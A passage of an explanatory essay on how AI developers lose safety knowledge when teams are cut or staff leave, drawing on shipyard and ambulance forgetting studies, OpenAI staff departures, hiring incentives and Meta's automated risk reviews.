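If λ is 0.75, a shipyard that stops building ships keeps 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next. Starting with 100 units, it has 75 after one month, 56 after two and 42 after three. Half the stock is gone in about 2.4 months.

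Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same American wartime shipbuilding programme using data from original records in the National Archives. He found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". A summary by Hidalgo, quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the earlier estimate at 15% to 25% a month and Thompson's at 3% to 6%. The table shows what these rates imply for a yard that stops production.

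| Estimate | Monthly loss | Time to lose half | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, high | 25% | 2.4 months | 3% |
| Argote and colleagues, low | 15% | 4.3 months | 14% |
| Thompson, high | 6% | 11 months | 48% |
| Thompson, low | 3% | 23 months | 69% |
| Thompson, if forgetting is zero | 0% | Never | 100% |

Thompson's records let him adjust for changes in what the yards were building. Without that adjustment, a yard that switched to an unfamiliar type of ship could seem to have lost knowledge, because it would need more hours per ship even if nobody had forgotten anything. Similarly, a safety team that moves to a new subject may publish less for a year, and an outsider could mistake this for a loss of ability.

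None of these rates can be carried over to an AI firm. A shipyard builds similar ships repeatedly, and researchers can count the hours each one takes, whereas safety work has no comparable unit. Safety knowledge can also go out of date even if nobody forgets it, because attackers find new methods and developers change their models. The equation counts former workers' experience as if they were still in the yard, so it describes a firm that is out of practice better than one that has dismissed its experts.

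The equation shows why the effects of a partial cut may take time to appear. If a team adds the same amount of knowledge, q, every month, its stock eventually settles at q/(1 − λ). A team that adds 10 units a month would settle at 40 units if λ were 0.75, or about 333 if λ were 0.97. If the firm then cut the team's output to four units a month, both stocks would eventually fall by 60%. After three months, the first would have fallen by 35% and the second by only 5%. In the second case, a manager who reviewed the cut after one quarter might conclude that it had done almost no harm, even though most of the loss was still to come.

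### When experienced people leave

Researchers need records on individual workers to separate the effect of departures from the effect of fading skills. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses such records on ambulance crews who attended injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. It measures performance by the total time a crew took to get a patient to hospital.

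David and Brachet's preferred estimate was that an ambulance company kept about 77% of the value of its current paramedics' past experience from one quarter to the next, and about 37% for paramedics who had left. At those rates, after a year the company would have 35% of the value of a current paramedic's past experience and 2% of a former paramedic's. They attributed about 62% of the companies' loss of know-how to staff turnover and the rest to the fading skills of those who stayed.

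The estimate of how newcomers performed was imprecise. It was consistent with a new paramedic's recent experience being worth as much as a veteran's, but even then the company would have lost most of what the veteran had learned in earlier years. By the same reasoning, a firm that replaces a safety researcher with someone equally talented gets the newcomer's future work but not the former researcher's knowledge of past tests.

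Ambulance work differs from safety research in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Speed fades faster than accuracy, and people forget fixed sequences of steps especially quickly, so a researcher's judgement may last longer than a paramedic's speed. David and Brachet also expect departures to do less damage when technology changes, because old experience is then worth less. When a specialist in an attack that no longer works leaves, the firm loses little of immediate use. But she may have been the person most likely to understand the next attack, which a count of past experience doesn't measure.

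### Losing a few well-connected people

The number of people cut can understate what a firm loses if those people connected their colleagues to one another. In a theoretical paper from 2000, the management scholars Susan Fisher and Margaret White argued that an organisation learns through networks of relationships, so a layoff can damage its ability to learn by more than the share of staff it removes.

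In a hypothetical firm, six safety researchers all talk to each other, six product engineers do the same, and one more person talks to all twelve. Information can pass between any two of the 13, directly or through her, so there are 78 connected pairs. If she leaves, the two groups lose contact and only 30 connected pairs remain. The firm loses 8% of its people and 62% of its connected pairs. If one of the other twelve left instead, it would lose only 15% of those pairs.

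Real networks are usually less fragile, because a researcher and an engineer who have never met can introduce themselves. But they need a reason to, and the person who left may have been the only one who knew they shared a problem.

OpenAI may have lost connections of this kind. Its Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, included five senior employees: Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. By April 2025, only Knight and Pachocki were still in the same or similar roles, the newsletter Obsolete reported. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, the safety teams lost far more than one person's work when he moved to research on AI reasoning, even though he stayed at the company.

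The company had some protection against such losses. Tejal Patwardhan began managing the Preparedness team's daily operations after Madry's move, so the new head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, didn't have to rebuild everything himself. When he later moved to healthcare, OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some capacity. Someone who changes departments can still answer questions about old tests, at least until they forget the details or leave the company. By the time he moved, Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, was leading the Safety Advisory Group.

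### Where the people and their research went

Superalignment's research continued elsewhere after OpenAI closed the team. Jan Leike announced in May 2024 that he was joining Anthropic, where his new team would work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and automating alignment research. Superalignment had published experiments on the second of these topics five months earlier. Ilya Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June.

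Other safety staff moved between competitors. Schulman, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, moved in February 2025 to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and also joined Murati's company. Each move took knowledge from one developer to another, though confidentiality agreements may have limited what the staff could use.

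Under Cohen and Levinthal's equation, the first firm may get back little of this knowledge. In the earlier invented example, half of competitors' research leaked out and the firm could use 30% of what was available. A rival's research project would therefore be worth 15% as much to the firm as the same project done in-house. If closing the team also cut the firm's absorptive capacity from 30% to 5%, the figure would fall to 2.5%.

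When a researcher moves to another company, the public may lose little or even gain. If she was short of computing power at the first company, she may get more at the second, and her results could protect the second company's users. But her knowledge of the first company's models, such as which tests gave misleading results, is of little use to her new employer. The first company's users lose the benefit of that knowledge, even if the field as a whole loses nothing.

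How much the field keeps also depends on what the new employer publishes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. The report was about AI research in general, but if the rules also cover safety papers, other developers will learn less from DeepMind's work, however many researchers it hires.

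Some former members of responsible-AI teams now work outside the large developers. Margaret Mitchell continued to publish papers at Hugging Face, including one in 2025 against building fully autonomous AI agents. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's team, co-founded a non-profit called Humane Intelligence. In August 2023 she helped organise an event at the DEF CON hacking conference where members of the public tried to make chatbots from several developers misbehave. The event was similar to Twitter's contest for finding bias, but it covered many companies' systems at once.

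Outside researchers can say things an employer might have blocked, but they usually can't test a product until it is released. Microsoft's team could warn about Bing Image Creator before launch because it worked inside the company. The careers outsiders can follow are mostly those of prominent people. If a junior tester leaves for an unrelated job, the field loses her knowledge, and publication records wouldn't show the loss.

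### Hiring again

A firm that regrets a cut can recruit new specialists if they are willing to join. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) examined whether competition for AI scientists makes firms commit to responsible AI. Research assistants searched the websites of 8,734 firms with AI patents or several AI job advertisements, and found published responsible-AI principles at only 125.

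Ahmed and Jia measured a firm's demand for AI scientists by its advertisements for AI jobs that required a doctorate. An increase of one unit on their logarithmic scale was associated with 22% higher odds of having published principles. For a firm unlikely to have principles, the difference is modest, since a 5% chance would become about 6%. Demand for experts in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had a similar association, while demand for other AI scientists had no clear association. Firms whose researchers wrote more papers with universities were also more likely to have principles.

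Their explanation is that AI scientists have bargaining power. These scientists often support responsible AI, and a firm that can't easily replace them has a reason to give them what they want. In 2018, for example, after employees had protested against an earlier military project, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, saying the contract might conflict with its new AI principles.

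The evidence for this explanation is limited. The regressions used only 496 observations because many firms lacked the necessary financial data. Firms that do advanced research may also publish principles because they understand the risks better or get more attention from journalists. Ahmed and Jia tried to rule out better understanding of the risks by comparing research with patenting. Patents had no clear association with principles. This suggests that working on AI isn't enough on its own to lead a firm to publish principles, but it doesn't show that scientists demanded them.

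Published principles are also a weak sign of what a firm does. Ahmed and Jia found that the documents were very similar, mostly covering privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. The researchers also note that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs. Google and Microsoft had both published principles and were competing hard for AI scientists when they cut their teams. Scientists may have enough bargaining power to get a firm to publish principles but not enough to protect a team.

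The scientists a firm finds hardest to recruit may have more influence over whether it rebuilds a safety team than the specialists it dismissed. If those scientists refuse offers because the firm closed the team, managers have a commercial reason to restore it. If the scientists care mainly about computing power and pay, managers may never have that reason. Social scientists and policy specialists have less leverage, because a firm can train and sell a model without them.

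Candidates who remember the last closure may also want more than a statement of principles, such as a guaranteed budget, the right to publish or a reporting line outside product development. A firm that had kept its university partnerships would have an advantage in recruiting them, since it would know more candidates and they would know people who still worked there.

The shipyard equation suggests that knowledge that lasts longer also takes longer to rebuild. A firm starting from nothing, with a team as productive as the old one, would recover half of its former stock of knowledge in 2.4 months if λ were 0.75, but in 23 months if λ were 0.97. Slow forgetting protects a firm that keeps its experts, but if they leave with most of what they know, the firm loses the product of many years' work. A new team can rebuild faster by reading old reports and calling former members, if the reports are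 good and the former members are willing to talk.

### Whether AI systems can replace the staff

AI could help a firm keep some of its experts' tacit knowledge. Pedota conducted 40 interviews with technical and business specialists at eight small and medium-sized Italian firms, and concluded that an AI system trained on experienced people's decisions can store part of what they know. One interviewee gave the example of a production director whose experience could become the company's asset instead of the director's. Other employees can then use that expertise and may learn from it, particularly if the system shows which factors led to its answer.

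A developer could try this by training a model on 3,000 of its safety team's old reviews, including the evidence the reviewers saw, the questions they asked and the changes they requested. The model could then produce a first review of a new product in minutes. The firm would have to do this before the team left. The model would capture only the reasoning in the records, so the 15 broken password scenarios would be missing if nobody had written them down.

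Pedota's interviewees also said that such a system can keep applying old patterns after the business has changed, and that staff who trust it may not notice. Pedota therefore argues that a firm needs people who know the subject to work closely with people who know AI, so that they can spot odd results and retrain the system. None of the eight firms was a large AI developer and the study didn't cover safety teams, but the warning fits safety work well, because the subject of that work changes with every new model. A firm that used AI to replace its last expert on a risk would also lose the person best able to tell when the AI was out of date.

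Meta has gone further than most firms in automating reviews. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to let AI handle up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and social risks of product changes. Previously, human reviewers had to approve changes before launch. Under the new system, a product team would in most cases fill in a questionnaire and immediately receive a decision listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still examine new and complex issues.

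Automation could improve reviews if the firm keeps its reviewers. If software handles 900 of every 1,000 changes, the same reviewers have ten times as long for each of the remaining 100. But if the firm dismisses nine in ten reviewers, those who remain have no more time per case than before. In either case, someone has to decide which changes are complex. A product team that doesn't recognise a risk won't mention it in a questionnaire, whereas a reviewer who knew the product might have asked about it.

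Even an AI system that did all of a safety team's research and testing perfectly would not replace the team's role in governance. That role depends on a recognised right to challenge a decision and get an answer. An AI reviewer has only the authority that the firm gives its results. Many human teams can only advise, so they lack that right too.

Employees can object without relying on their managers by refusing to sign an assessment, going to a director, contacting a regulator or resigning in public, as Leike did. A product manager who dislikes an automated review may be able to reword the questionnaire and rerun the review until the product passes. But an AI reviewer has no bonus or promotion to lose, so it could report a problem that a nervous employee would leave out.

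A firm could give automated reviews more force by recording every attempt and blocking any release that failed until a named person outside the product group accepted the risk in writing. That person would have to judge whether the automated review had found a real danger or made a mistake. With no specialists left to ask, she would be much like the board in the invented pharmacy case, which could refuse a release but couldn't interpret the test results.
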